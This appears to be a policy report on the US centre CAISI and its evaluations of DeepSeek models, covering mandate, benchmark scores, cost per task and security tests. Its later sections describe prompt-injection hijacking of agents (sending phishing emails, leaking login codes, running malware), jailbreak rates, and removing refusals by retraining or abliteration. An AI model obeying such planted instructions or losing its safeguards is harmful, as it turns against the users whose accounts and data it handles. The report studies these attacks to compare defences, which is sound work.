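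Seven Republican senators wrote to Lutnick on 1 August 2025, asking him to look for back doors in models like R1 and to explain how he would use CAISI (Office of Senator Young, 2025). Both documents had already appeared by then, so the letter came too late to explain the mandate. The senators cited press reports and a security company's discovery of an exposed DeepSeek database, and did not mention OpenAI. They therefore had other grounds for concern and may not have needed OpenAI's submission to prompt it.

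Americans for Responsible Innovation attributed the institute's survival to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public. That explanation fits the evidence better than one company's lobbying does. OpenAI probably helped shape how the administration described CAISI's job. But it did not start the testing of Chinese models if Remler's account is correct, and there is no sign that it suggested the clause on talking points. Drafts or emails from the Commerce Department might show whether Lutnick's staff worked from OpenAI's text. On the current evidence, CAISI would probably have received a similar assignment without OpenAI's request, perhaps in different words.

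### What the mandate left out

Neither document sets a deadline for publishing results. The only instruction to publish evaluations of Chinese models covers talking points and censorship, and it applies only "as appropriate", so officials decide whether to publish. When NIST announced the DeepSeek evaluation, it left out that qualification and described the Plan as directing CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department had published three assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, each weeks or months after completing the technical work. Remler proposed a limit of 72 hours after a model's release. That would suit a quick check for known weaknesses but leave very little time to search for back doors.

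In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, one of the seven senators, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI and UK AISI still released a joint assessment of a Moonshot model's hacking abilities that July. In August, however, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship. Khanna (2026) quoted the Action Plan's clause in full, including the two words that allow officials not to publish.

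The mandate also came without a budget. In 2026 CAISI had its annual $10 million plus about $5 million from a loan spread over two years, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Remler thinks $60 million a year would pay for regular evaluations of Chinese models along with CAISI's other work. No statute set out CAISI's duties either, so a later secretary could drop them. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules then allowed.

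Unlike with Chinese models, the White House did not tell CAISI to publish the results of its tests on American ones. CAISI's public evaluations of Chinese models use American models as the standard of comparison. In Just Security, Remler defends concentrating on China on the grounds that American developers already publish extensive test results and Chinese developers publish very little. Discretion also has a practical purpose, because a company may not hand over an unreleased model if the government will publish its weaknesses. But a developer's own report is no substitute for an independent one. Readers of CAISI's publications can learn how often a DeepSeek model fails compared with an American one, but much less about the dangers CAISI has found in American models.

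Finally, nothing happens to a model that does badly. Transformer points out that neither federal agencies nor AI companies have any legal duty to act on CAISI's findings. However, other agencies can write NIST's voluntary guidelines into contracts. Remler gives the example of NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive unclassified information, which became a condition of defence contracts. The Commerce Department can also restrict foreign technology under separate powers, as it did in 2024 with the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. Neither the mission statement nor the Action Plan links those powers to test results. A Chinese model that passed every test would gain nothing either, because CAISI does not issue certificates.

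## Did the 2025 evaluation show that DeepSeek was weaker and dearer?

CAISI showed convincingly that DeepSeek's models were weaker than the best American ones at hacking and programming. Its claim that they were also more expensive was much less secure, because CAISI compared their costs with those of only one American model, and DeepSeek had cut its prices by at least half the day before CAISI published. In May 2026 CAISI found that a newer DeepSeek model was usually cheaper than its closest American rival.

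### Seven models and 19 benchmarks

*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* came out on 30 September 2025. Axios described it as the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against leading American models. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025), an update called R1-0528 (May 2025) and V3.1 (August 2025). It compared them with Anthropic's Opus 4 and three OpenAI models: the flagship GPT-5, the smaller and cheaper GPT-5-mini, and gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI had asked the government for a comparison of this kind.

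A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. CAISI used 19 benchmarks. Thirteen measured performance, and the rest covered matters such as security and political slant. Several are public, and Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) lists programming problems and American mathematics contests among them. CAISI built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

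In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford (2025), who makes AI models with their refusals removed, called the evaluation "advocacy research" because outsiders could not reproduce the results of its private tests. That is a real drawback, but keeping tests private also prevents a developer from training its model on the answers. Most of the capability scores that follow come from public tests, which anyone with enough computing power can repeat on DeepSeek's weights.

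### Scores by field

CAISI tested a Moonshot model in November 2025, and in December NIST published the model's scores alongside those of the seven earlier models except GPT-5-mini. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved, as reported in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. The last column shows the best American model's score on each test minus V3.1's.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | V3.1 | R1-0528 | R1 | American lead over V3.1 (points) |
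|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CVE-Bench | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 | 30.0 |
| Cyber | Cybench | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 | 33.5 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 | 11.9 |
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 | 1.2 |
| Knowledge | MMMLU | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 82.7 | 5.5 |
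| Science | GPQA | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 | 7.6 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 75.0 | 5.6 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 | 14.3 |

The gap was widest in the two cyber tests. CVE-Bench requires a model to exploit known flaws in real software, and Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. The best American model solved over 80 per cent more of these tasks than V3.1. NIST put the advantage in software and cyber tasks at "over 20%", which fits the software test but greatly understates the lead in the cyber tests.

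GPT-5's Cybench score should be adjusted down slightly, because NIST reports three cases in which the model found an answer online instead of working it out. NIST reports no such cases for Opus 4, R1 or R1-0528. Even if GPT-5 solved three whole tasks only because of those answers, excluding them would reduce its 33.5-point lead by only 7.5 points.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in open-source programs. V3.1 trailed Opus 4 by 12 points but solved more than twice as many problems as R1. Scores on this test depend heavily on the software around the model and on how many attempts or how much text the tester allows. The Decoder lists 68.4 per cent for V3.1-Terminus, a minor update of V3.1. That is nearly 14 points above CAISI's result for V3.1, a larger gap than Opus 4's lead over V3.1. CAISI has said that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators',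 so the gap doesn't show that it treated DeepSeek unfairly. The ranking within CAISI's own table is therefore more useful than any single percentage.

On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects, V3.1 scored 1.2 points below the top-scoring model, a difference few users would notice. But every model in the table scored between 85 and 91 per cent, so the test may have become too easy to distinguish them.

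The claim that DeepSeek had caught up in mathematics holds against Anthropic's Opus 4 but not against OpenAI's GPT-5. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on both contests and trailed GPT-5 on both, by 5.6 and 14.3 points. On OTIS-AIME, a practice version of a school competition, GPT-5 solved 18 per cent more problems than V3.1, nearly as large a relative gap as the one in software.

GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight tests, but V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three and gpt-oss on six. Hartford complained that CAISI had left out open models such as Meta's Llama and the French Mistral, but overlooked gpt-oss, which is also open. Including gpt-oss made DeepSeek look better, although gpt-oss is much smaller than V3.1. In September 2025, someone who wanted to download a model and run it privately had good reason, at least on capability, to choose V3.1 over gpt-oss, the American alternative in CAISI's study.

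### The cost of a solved task

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. They charge more for output, the text a model writes, than for input, the text it reads. A low rate can still lead to a high bill if the model writes a lot before it reaches an answer. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the AI industry, therefore argues that buyers should look at cost per task, as CAISI did, instead of cost per token.

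To compare prices, CAISI needed an American model about as capable as V3.1, since a comparison with GPT-5 would have mixed up price and quality. It used GPT-5-mini. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, CAISI picked the smaller model to match V3.1's performance, explained the choice and acknowledged its limits.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) describes how CAISI made the same kind of comparison for a later DeepSeek model:

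1. CAISI dropped every American model that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini remained.
2. It ran both models on the same benchmarks. In tasks where a model acts as an agent, such as repairing a program, it limited the work with a budget of "weighted tokens".
3. It kept only the tasks that both models solved.
4. It worked out what each model's tokens would cost at the developer's published prices, with separate rates for new input, repeated input and output.
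5. It averaged the cost per task within each benchmark and compared the two averages.

A budget of weighted tokens limits how long a model may keep trying, and some tokens use up more of it than others. CAISI defines weighted tokens in an appendix to the 2025 report. For V4 Pro, it allowed a million weighted tokens for each task in its own cyber benchmark and half a million for SWE-bench Verified. The dollar cost is calculated separately.

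Step 3 makes the comparison fair in one respect, because both models have done the same work. But it leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which customers also pay for, so a model that often fails expensively will look cheaper in this calculation than on a customer's bill. In step 1, CAISI removed American models that cost much more, so it compared DeepSeek with the best-value American model. That comparison is useful to a buyer but doesn't show what American models cost in general.

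In 2025, CAISI found that GPT-5-mini cost 35 per cent less than V3.1 on average across the 13 performance benchmarks. At that rate, a task that cost a dollar with V3.1 would cost 65 cents with GPT-5-mini, which makes V3.1 about 54 per cent more expensive. MeriTalk wrongly reported that V3.1 cost 35 per cent more. Tom's Hardware applied the result to American models as a group, although the finding concerned only GPT-5-mini and V3.1. NIST had encouraged that reading by saying in its summary that DeepSeek models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models".

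### Three objections to the 35 per cent

Hartford wrote that DeepSeek's models "allegedly cost more per token (no methodology provided)". CAISI's claim was about the cost of completing tasks, not the cost per token. The complaint about methodology is a fair criticism of NIST's web announcement, which gave the result in one sentence that did not name GPT-5-mini. If Daily Security Review describes the full report correctly, the complaint does not apply to it.

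Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) offered a different explanation, that DeepSeek was cheaper on paper but lost this advantage through retries and extra steps. Published prices support only part of this. VentureBeat lists DeepSeek's rates before the cut as $0.56 per million tokens of new input and $1.68 per million of output. GPT-5-mini cost $0.25 and $2.00, according to LLM Stats' *DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale vs GPT-5 mini Comparison* (2026). DeepSeek's output was therefore 16 per cent cheaper, but its new input cost more than twice as much. On a task with a lot of new input and little output, GPT-5-mini could be cheaper even if both models used the same number of tokens.

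The price cut is a more serious objection. DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp on 29 September 2025 (Epoch AI, *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp*). DeepSeek (2025) announced an immediate cut of more than half in its API prices and said the new model performed on a par with V3.1-Terminus. The price of new input fell from $0.56 to $0.28, and the price of output from $1.68 to $0.42.

If V3.2-Exp needed as many tokens as V3.1, the task that had cost a dollar would now cost between 25 and 50 cents, depending on its mix of input and output. DeepSeek would then be cheaper than GPT-5-mini, at 65 cents. CAISI could hardly have repeated its tests overnight, and its result may have been accurate for the prices it used. But NIST published the claim in the present tense, and the announcement, which it updated on 20 November, still does not mention the price cut.

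Tests by others suggest that the reversal was real, though they cover narrow kinds of work. In *FormalProofBench* (2026), a test of graduate-level mathematical proofs, V3.2 without reasoning solved 8 per cent of the problems at $0.12 each, and GPT-5-mini solved 7 per cent at $0.21. With reasoning, V3.2 solved only 3 per cent at $0.13. Success rates this low are weak evidence of which model is more accurate, but the difference in cost is clearer. In *GISA* (2026), a test of web-search assistants, V3.2 with reasoning was among the models that used the most tokens, yet it cost $0.26 per query. GPT-5.2, a much more expensive model than GPT-5-mini, cost $1.72.

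The 35 per cent figure may not apply to companies that host the model themselves. Ticong reports that CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using the vendors' APIs. In the V4 evaluation, CAISI also ran the DeepSeek model itself, on rented chips, but calculated the cost from DeepSeek's API prices. If it priced V3.1 the same way, as seems likely, the figure applies to customers of DeepSeek's API. A company that runs the weights on its own machines pays for chips, electricity and staff instead. It might pay less per task if the machines are busy all day, and far more if they are idle.

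Hartford accused NIST of blurring these situations by counting downloads while warning about national security. The cost claim has the same problem. The price comparison applies only to API customers, because only they pay DeepSeek's prices. CAISI's tests of the weights are most informative about people who host the model themselves.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026

CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026, and NIST published the results on 1 May. CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, but it was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks in the cost comparison. Across the seven, its cost per task ranged from 53 per cent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent more. CAISI left out two other benchmarks because its method could not yet handle partial scores on one and the GPT-5.4 mini run had technical problems on the other.

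The two models were well matched. V4 Pro scored at least as high as GPT-5.4 mini on all seven benchmarks, although CAISI estimated its score on the cyber test from a subset of the tasks. NIST published the cost results under the heading "DeepSeek V4 Costs Less Than Other Models Of Similar Capability". A testing centre trying to make Chinese models look bad would have had little reason to publish that, so the 2025 comparison is harder to dismiss as deliberate fraud, although the 2025 figure is still out of date.

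Caching partly explains why a model can be cheaper on some benchmarks and more expensive on others. When an AI agent works on a task, its software sends the model the whole conversation again at each step. The provider can store the processed form of text the model has already read and charge much less for reading it again. The following example uses the prices in the V4 evaluation for a hypothetical task with 100,000 tokens of input and 20,000 of output.

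| Model | Price per million tokens (new input / cached input / output) | Cost if all input is new | Cost if all input is cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 / $0.0145 / $3.48 | $0.174 + $0.070 = about $0.24 | $0.001 + $0.070 = about $0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 / $0.075 / $4.50 | $0.075 + $0.090 = about $0.17 | $0.008 + $0.090 = about $0.10 |

With new input, GPT-5.4 mini is about a third cheaper. With cached input, V4 Pro is about a quarter cheaper, because DeepSeek charges 1/120 of its new-text price for cached text, while OpenAI charges a tenth. On this task the two cost the same when the provider can reuse about three-quarters of the input. A company that asks one question about each of a thousand different contracts might therefore prefer GPT-5.4 mini, while one that runs a coding agent for dozens of steps on the same files might save money with V4 Pro. The example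 ignores differences in how much the models write.

Later measurements also suggest that DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash is inexpensive for its capability. In *EarthVerse* (2026), a set of tasks about natural hazards and the Earth's climate, V4 Flash used nearly 390,000 tokens per task, more than most of the other models, but its whole evaluation cost only $44. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly lower, 72.2 against 73.5, and cost $966. These totals are rough because they apply a single price to every token, but no plausible correction would close the gap. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that no model tracked by the firm Artificial Analysis was both more capable and cheaper per task than an updated V4 Flash.

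American developers have responded to Chinese competition. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent and that of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 per cent, while Anthropic dropped a planned increase for one of its models. A government price comparison can go out of date in a day, as the 2025 one did, so CAISI would do better to publish the number of tokens each model used on each task. Readers could then calculate the cost at the prices they pay.

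### What adoption and price have to do with safety

NIST announced that downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek before then.

Usage data are more informative than download counts. Ticong cites CAISI's figure of 97.5 million queries to V3.1 in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models. This was about 25 per cent more than the first-month total for the American open-weight model in the comparison, presumably gpt-oss. NIST later reported that Kimi K2 Thinking's first-month downloads on Hugging Face were 10 per cent of R1's and under 5 per cent of gpt-oss's. So although DeepSeek was spreading quickly, people must have downloaded gpt-oss more than twice as often as R1 in the month after each came out.

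OpenAI had released gpt-oss partly to compete with Chinese developers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that without such a release "the world was gonna be mostly built on Chinese open-source models" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI, whose models CAISI was testing, therefore had a direct commercial interest in CAISI's adoption figures.

An agency deciding which foreign models to test first should count their users, because a security flaw can do far more damage in a model built into thousands of products than in one that nobody runs. Price matters too, since a cheap model is likely to spread further. By that logic, a finding that DeepSeek costs more than an American equivalent should slightly reduce the concern, because buyers would have a reason to switch.

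Chan and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Cheaper, open and intelligent* that Chinese models were gaining American users because they were affordable and efficient. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that cost, the freedom to customise and near-frontier performance were leading people to adopt them, and that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance buyers wanted. The committee was warning against Chinese models, so it had no motive to praise them. Its conclusion is hard to reconcile with NIST's statement a year earlier that DeepSeek lagged in cost, though each could have been right about the models and prices at the time.

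Price and adoption also matter for industrial reasons. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models help Chinese industry by letting factories, logistics networks and robot makers use AI at low cost. This is a legitimate subject for a government to study, and CAISI's instructions under the Action Plan included assessing international competition. But a factory's savings from using V3.1 are not evidence that the model is unsafe.

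A weakness that makes a model less competitive can also make it safer. The weakness V3.1 showed on the cyber tests made it less useful both to a security company looking for flaws and to a criminal trying to break into someone else's network. NIST listed the low scores among DeepSeek's shortcomings, but a freely downloadable model that matched GPT-5 at hacking would have been more worrying for public safety.

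### CAISI's caveats and Lutnick's statement

CAISI's report called its findings preliminary and acknowledged that its measures "are known to have methodological limitations". It also warned, as quoted by MeriTalk, that including a model did not imply endorsement or assert "superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general". The disclaimer about superiority is rather too broad, since GPT-5 did better than V3.1 on the Cybench tasks, solving 73.5 per cent of them to V3.1's 40 per cent. It makes more sense as a warning that the results might not carry over to other work or other ways of running the models.

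Commerce Secretary Lutnick dropped this caution in the announcement, saying "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The scores support "trailing far behind" for hacking and, to a lesser degree, for programming, but not for general knowledge, where V3.1 was almost level. "American AI" is also too broad, because V3.1 beat one of the American models on six of eight tests. Epoch AI ranked DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, released the day before Lutnick spoke, tenth among the 142 models it then tracked.

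Lutnick then said that DeepSeek's weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested only one Chinese company's models, so it had no evidence about other foreign models, such as Mistral's. A weaker model is also not necessarily more dangerous. A company that picks the second-best programming model may lose time and money, but the security risk depends on how the model behaves when somebody tries to misuse or hijack it. CAISI tested this too, and DeepSeek did far worse there than in mathematics or general knowledge.

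## Were DeepSeek's models easier to misuse and hijack?

DeepSeek's models were easier to misuse and hijack in the tests that CAISI ran in 2025. A common jailbreak worked on them almost every time, and agents built on them followed planted instructions far more often than agents built on the leading American models. It is less certain how much of the gap came from DeepSeek's training, because CAISI probably tested the closed American models with their providers' filters on and DeepSeek's models with none. Later academic tests found gaps of very different sizes, and in two of them DeepSeek's models did slightly better than OpenAI's.

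### Planted instructions and malicious requests

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a recent version of the hijacking test. A model works as an agent in a simulated office, with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI hides an attacker's instructions in this material and records whether the agent carries them out, partly or in full. NIST reported that hijacked agents in the simulated 2025 tests sent phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away passwords), downloaded and ran malicious programs, and passed the user's login details to the attacker. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the American frontier models.

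In the jailbreaking test, CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique to make overtly malicious requests. R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. By 2026 CAISI was using 30 short requests about hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It spelled out the purpose because many hacking tasks can be legitimate, such as when a company tests its own network. It also began to measure how much relevant detail each answer contained, since a jailbroken model may agree to help and then write nothing useful.

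NIST calls R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model in both tests, so the headline figures are the most favourable to DeepSeek. V3.1, released three months later, was better at programming but less secure. News reports on the full evaluation give some rates for the other models.

| Test | DeepSeek | American models | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking, average | R1-0528: 12 times the American rate | No rate given | NIST |
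| Hijacking: trying to send out the user's two-factor login codes | R1: 37% | 4% | Ticong |
| Hijacking: sending phishing emails | V3.1: 48% | Leading American model: 0% | Daily Security Review |
| Jailbreaking | R1-0528: 94% | 8% | NIST |
| Jailbreaking, as a range | 95–100% | 5–12% | Ticong |

Ticong's range for DeepSeek starts just above NIST's 94 per cent, so the two may count answers differently. NIST's announcement did not include the number of requests or hijacking attempts. This hardly matters for the jailbreaking result, because even if CAISI had used only 30 requests, R1-0528 would have answered about 28 and a typical American model two or three. Chance could not plausibly produce that difference.

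The "12 times" figure is more fragile because it divides by a small number. Suppose attackers succeed against an American agent in 3 attempts out of 100 and against a DeepSeek agent in 36. The ratio is 12. If three more attacks on the American agent succeed, the ratio falls to six, although the DeepSeek agent is as easy to hijack as before. A ratio of 12 would also fit rates of 0.5 and 6 per cent, which would be a much smaller problem. The rates for R1 and V3.1 suggest the problem was large, but they cover single malicious tasks and models less secure than R1-0528. Someone deciding whether to let an agent read their mail would learn more from the rates of 37 and 48 per cent than from the ratio.

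### Known attacks and new ones

A low score on these tests shows only that a model resisted the attacks CAISI tried, and someone who studied the model might still find a new way in. CAISI had already seen this with an American model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It withstood older hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but NIST reports that the success rate rose sharply once testers developed attacks specifically for it. American developers may well have trained their models against the common jailbreak that CAISI used in 2025, in which case the 8 per cent measures how well they had blocked a known attack.

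The UK AI Security Institute also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But for some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another, though the two were released only six months apart. Differences in security can therefore be real and useful to know about even when no model is safe.

A public hijacking competition also found large differences between models. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and succeeded at least once against every model. Their success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference between two American models. These rates are not comparable with those in the table, because they count every attempt, including the many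 that were unlikely to work. But they show that a 12-fold gap between two developers is not unusual, and that knowing a model is American tells you little about how secure it is.

CAISI, which helped to analyse the results, also reports in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that more capable models were not always more secure. Attacks that worked on well-defended models also tended to work on weaker ones, but seldom the other way round. Criminals can therefore reuse attacks they devised for harder targets on weakly defended models, which puts those models' users at risk.

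### Filters on one side of the comparison

CAISI must have reached GPT-5 and Opus 4 through an online service, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release those models' weights. Ticong wrote that CAISI ran all the models from local copies of their weights, which cannot be true of these two. In its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI queried the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud APIs and, for the security tests, left on the system-level safeguards that the public gets. It downloaded the Chinese models, ran them on rented servers and added no filters. CAISI probably did much the same in 2025.

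An insurance company that wants an assistant to read claims can use GPT-5 through OpenAI's API or install V3.1 on its own machines. The API includes OpenAI's filters along with the model, while V3.1 comes with only the refusals that DeepSeek trained into it. CAISI's comparison suits this company well because it shows what each option provides before the company adds anything of its own. If CAISI had turned off OpenAI's filters to make the comparison symmetrical, it would have described a product that the company cannot buy.

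The comparison is less useful for judging how the developers trained their models. If a filter blocked GPT-5's instructions for writing malware, CAISI would count a refusal, and a reader might wrongly credit GPT-5's training. The 94 per cent for R1-0528 reflects DeepSeek's training alone, while the 8 per cent may reflect both training and filters. Anyone arguing that DeepSeek neglected safety in training needs to know how much the filters contributed.

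The results also don't cover people who use DeepSeek's own app or API, where DeepSeek can add filters, or customers of hosts that add their own. CAISI warned in 2026 that tests through those services might give different results, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations". Hartford advises companies not to rely on any model's own refusals and to run a separate guard model that screens both requests and answers. A company that took this advice would presumably see a rate of harmful answers far below 94 per cent, but CAISI did not test that setup.

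CAISI could separate the two effects. For its capability tests in 2026, it used versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. It did not publish jailbreaking results for those versions. Comparing such results with the ones it did publish would show how much the safeguards add. CAISI could also test every model, Chinese and American, behind the same guard model. A company could then see how much of DeepSeek's weakness it could fix cheaply.

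### gpt-oss, Llama and the missing comparisons

Hartford accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than "heavily safety-tuned" American ones, which he attributes to DeepSeek spending less on safety training. But he argues that testing the models CAISI left out, such as Meta's Llama, would have shown that open models generally have fewer layers of protection than closed ones. He also wanted a comparison with early American models such as GPT-3. That might be fairer to DeepSeek as a young company, but it would not help anyone choosing a model in 2025.

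CAISI also tested gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that can be downloaded and doesn't come with the company's filters. If gpt-oss refused most of the malicious requests in the jailbreaking test, neither filters nor openness can explain the whole gap between DeepSeek and the American models.

NIST's announcement gives no separate score for gpt-oss. If the 8 per cent is a simple average over all four American models, gpt-oss cannot have answered more than about a third of the requests, even if the other three answered none. Ticong's range suggests it answered at most 12 per cent. Both calculations assume that CAISI counted gpt-oss among the reference models in this test, which seems likely because NIST lists it among the four American models evaluated. If so, an American company had released an open model that resisted a common jailbreak far better than DeepSeek's models did.

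Hartford calls the larger version of gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gives no figures. His claim and CAISI's could both be true, because CAISI used one common technique, while Hartford, who makes models with their refusals removed, knows many others. A model that an expert can jailbreak easily may still refuse when someone tries a trick copied from the internet.

The objection is harder to answer for hijacking. NIST compared R1-0528 with "U.S. frontier models" in that test and with "U.S. reference models" in the jailbreaking test. It may have used the narrower term to exclude gpt-oss, which was less capable than GPT-5 and Opus 4. The "12 times" figure could therefore compare a Chinese open model only with American closed ones. A score for gpt-oss would show whether openness explains any of the difference.

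An earlier study did compare R1 with Llama. At the start of 2025, researchers at Cisco and its subsidiary Robust Intelligence, working with the University of Pennsylvania, tested six models using an automated jailbreaking method and 50 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* lists the other four models as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. R1 blocked none of the requests, but the attack also succeeded 96 per cent of the time against Llama 3.1 405B and 86 per cent against GPT-4o, compared with 26 per cent against o1.

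This was the study behind Lehane's charge that DeepSeek's models more readily explain how to commit crimes. The results support him when those models are compared with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, but offer little support when they are compared with GPT-4o, against which 43 of the 50 attacks succeeded. The results also partly support Hartford, since the leading American open model of the time was nearly as vulnerable as R1. All six models are now old, and the study is mainly useful as evidence of what OpenAI knew when it made its request.

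### Refusals that users can remove

CAISI wrote in 2026 that its prompt tests give "a lower bound" on how easily people can misuse an open-weight model. These tests change only the wording of a request. Somebody who has downloaded the weights can also retrain the model on examples in which it complies, or alter the parameters that make it refuse, a method known as abliteration. A model that refuses 92 per cent of malicious requests when a user rewords them might refuse almost none after either change.

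This weakens the contrast between DeepSeek and gpt-oss. A careless or unskilled user would find R1-0528 far more helpful in committing a crime, but a skilled one could remove the refusals from either model and choose the more capable one. The hacking and programming scores matter more to that user than the jailbreaking score, and V3.1 was ahead of gpt-oss in programming and slightly behind it in hacking. A government worried about organised criminals should therefore pay at least as much attention to an open model's abilities as to its refusals.

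Closed models can also lose their safeguards, because some developers let customers retrain them through an online service. *Illusory Safety* (2025), published in February 2025 by the research organisation FAR.AI, tested R1 and the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers retrain. It found that retraining on harmful examples could undo the safeguards of both open and closed models. Providers of closed models can screen the examples before training starts and close the accounts of customers who misuse the service, although Google did not screen examples for Gemini at the time.

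FAR.AI later tested the safeguards of DeepSeek V4 Pro. One of its attacks took an attacker about two and a half hours and worked 99.6 per cent of the time, though it requires more control over the model than a chat app allows. *Security Stress Test* treats another attack as more worrying because the jailbreak it used was already public. A provider that learns of a public jailbreak can add a filter for all its customers at once. DeepSeek can train a better model, but it can't change the copies of V4 Pro that people already have.

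People who download the weights can strengthen the model's safeguards as well as weaken them. Ticong reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University made a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which they say blocks nearly all common threats. This helps a business that wants a safer model for its customers, but it doesn't stop criminals from using the original.

Criminals appear to use DeepSeek. CSIS cites the security company Check Point, which found criminal networks using it to write programs that steal passwords and payment data. CSIS adds that hackers used the model to get around banks' fraud checks. This confirms that the danger extends beyond simulations, but it doesn't show how much DeepSeek contributed, since the same criminals might have managed with another model or existing tools.

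The lower-bound argument applies to misuse but is much weaker for hijacking. A hijacker usually cannot alter the model, because it runs on the victim's computer or with the victim's provider, and the victim has good reason to strengthen the defences. A company that runs DeepSeek's weights can restrict what its agent does, for example by requiring an employee to approve any email to a new address. The company might then suffer far fewer successful attacks than CAISI measured on an unprotected agent.

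### Newer tests of DeepSeek's models

Academic researchers have since tested DeepSeek's later models with other attacks and have not always found the large gap that CAISI did. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) examined "resource hijacking", in which an attacker exploits the way an agent uses resources such as knowledge, materials and energy. With the same agent software and settings for every model, the attacks succeeded 89.6 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 84.1 per cent against DeepSeek V4 Pro and 82.8 per cent against Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. When every model fails this often, a company gains little by switching models, and the weakness probably lies in how people build agents.

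Another test, in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), involved agents that plan a robot's actions. With no guardrail in place, DeepSeek V3.2 led to the harmful outcome for 41.9 per cent of malicious instructions, and GPT-4o for 47.7 per cent. DeepSeek's small advantage is not very impressive, because GPT-4o was a much older model by then. The result is better evidence that both models needed outside protection.

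The kind of attack also affects which model looks safer. *LITMUS* (2026) compared V3.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as agents in a real computer operating system. The two models reacted in fundamentally different ways to openly hostile wording, and the researchers concluded that a rhetorical trick that works on one model may not work on another. Both were more vulnerable to malicious content that came through their tools or working material than to direct requests. CAISI's jailbreaking result is based on one common technique. Another technique might have produced a different gap, but is unlikely to have eliminated the 86-point difference.

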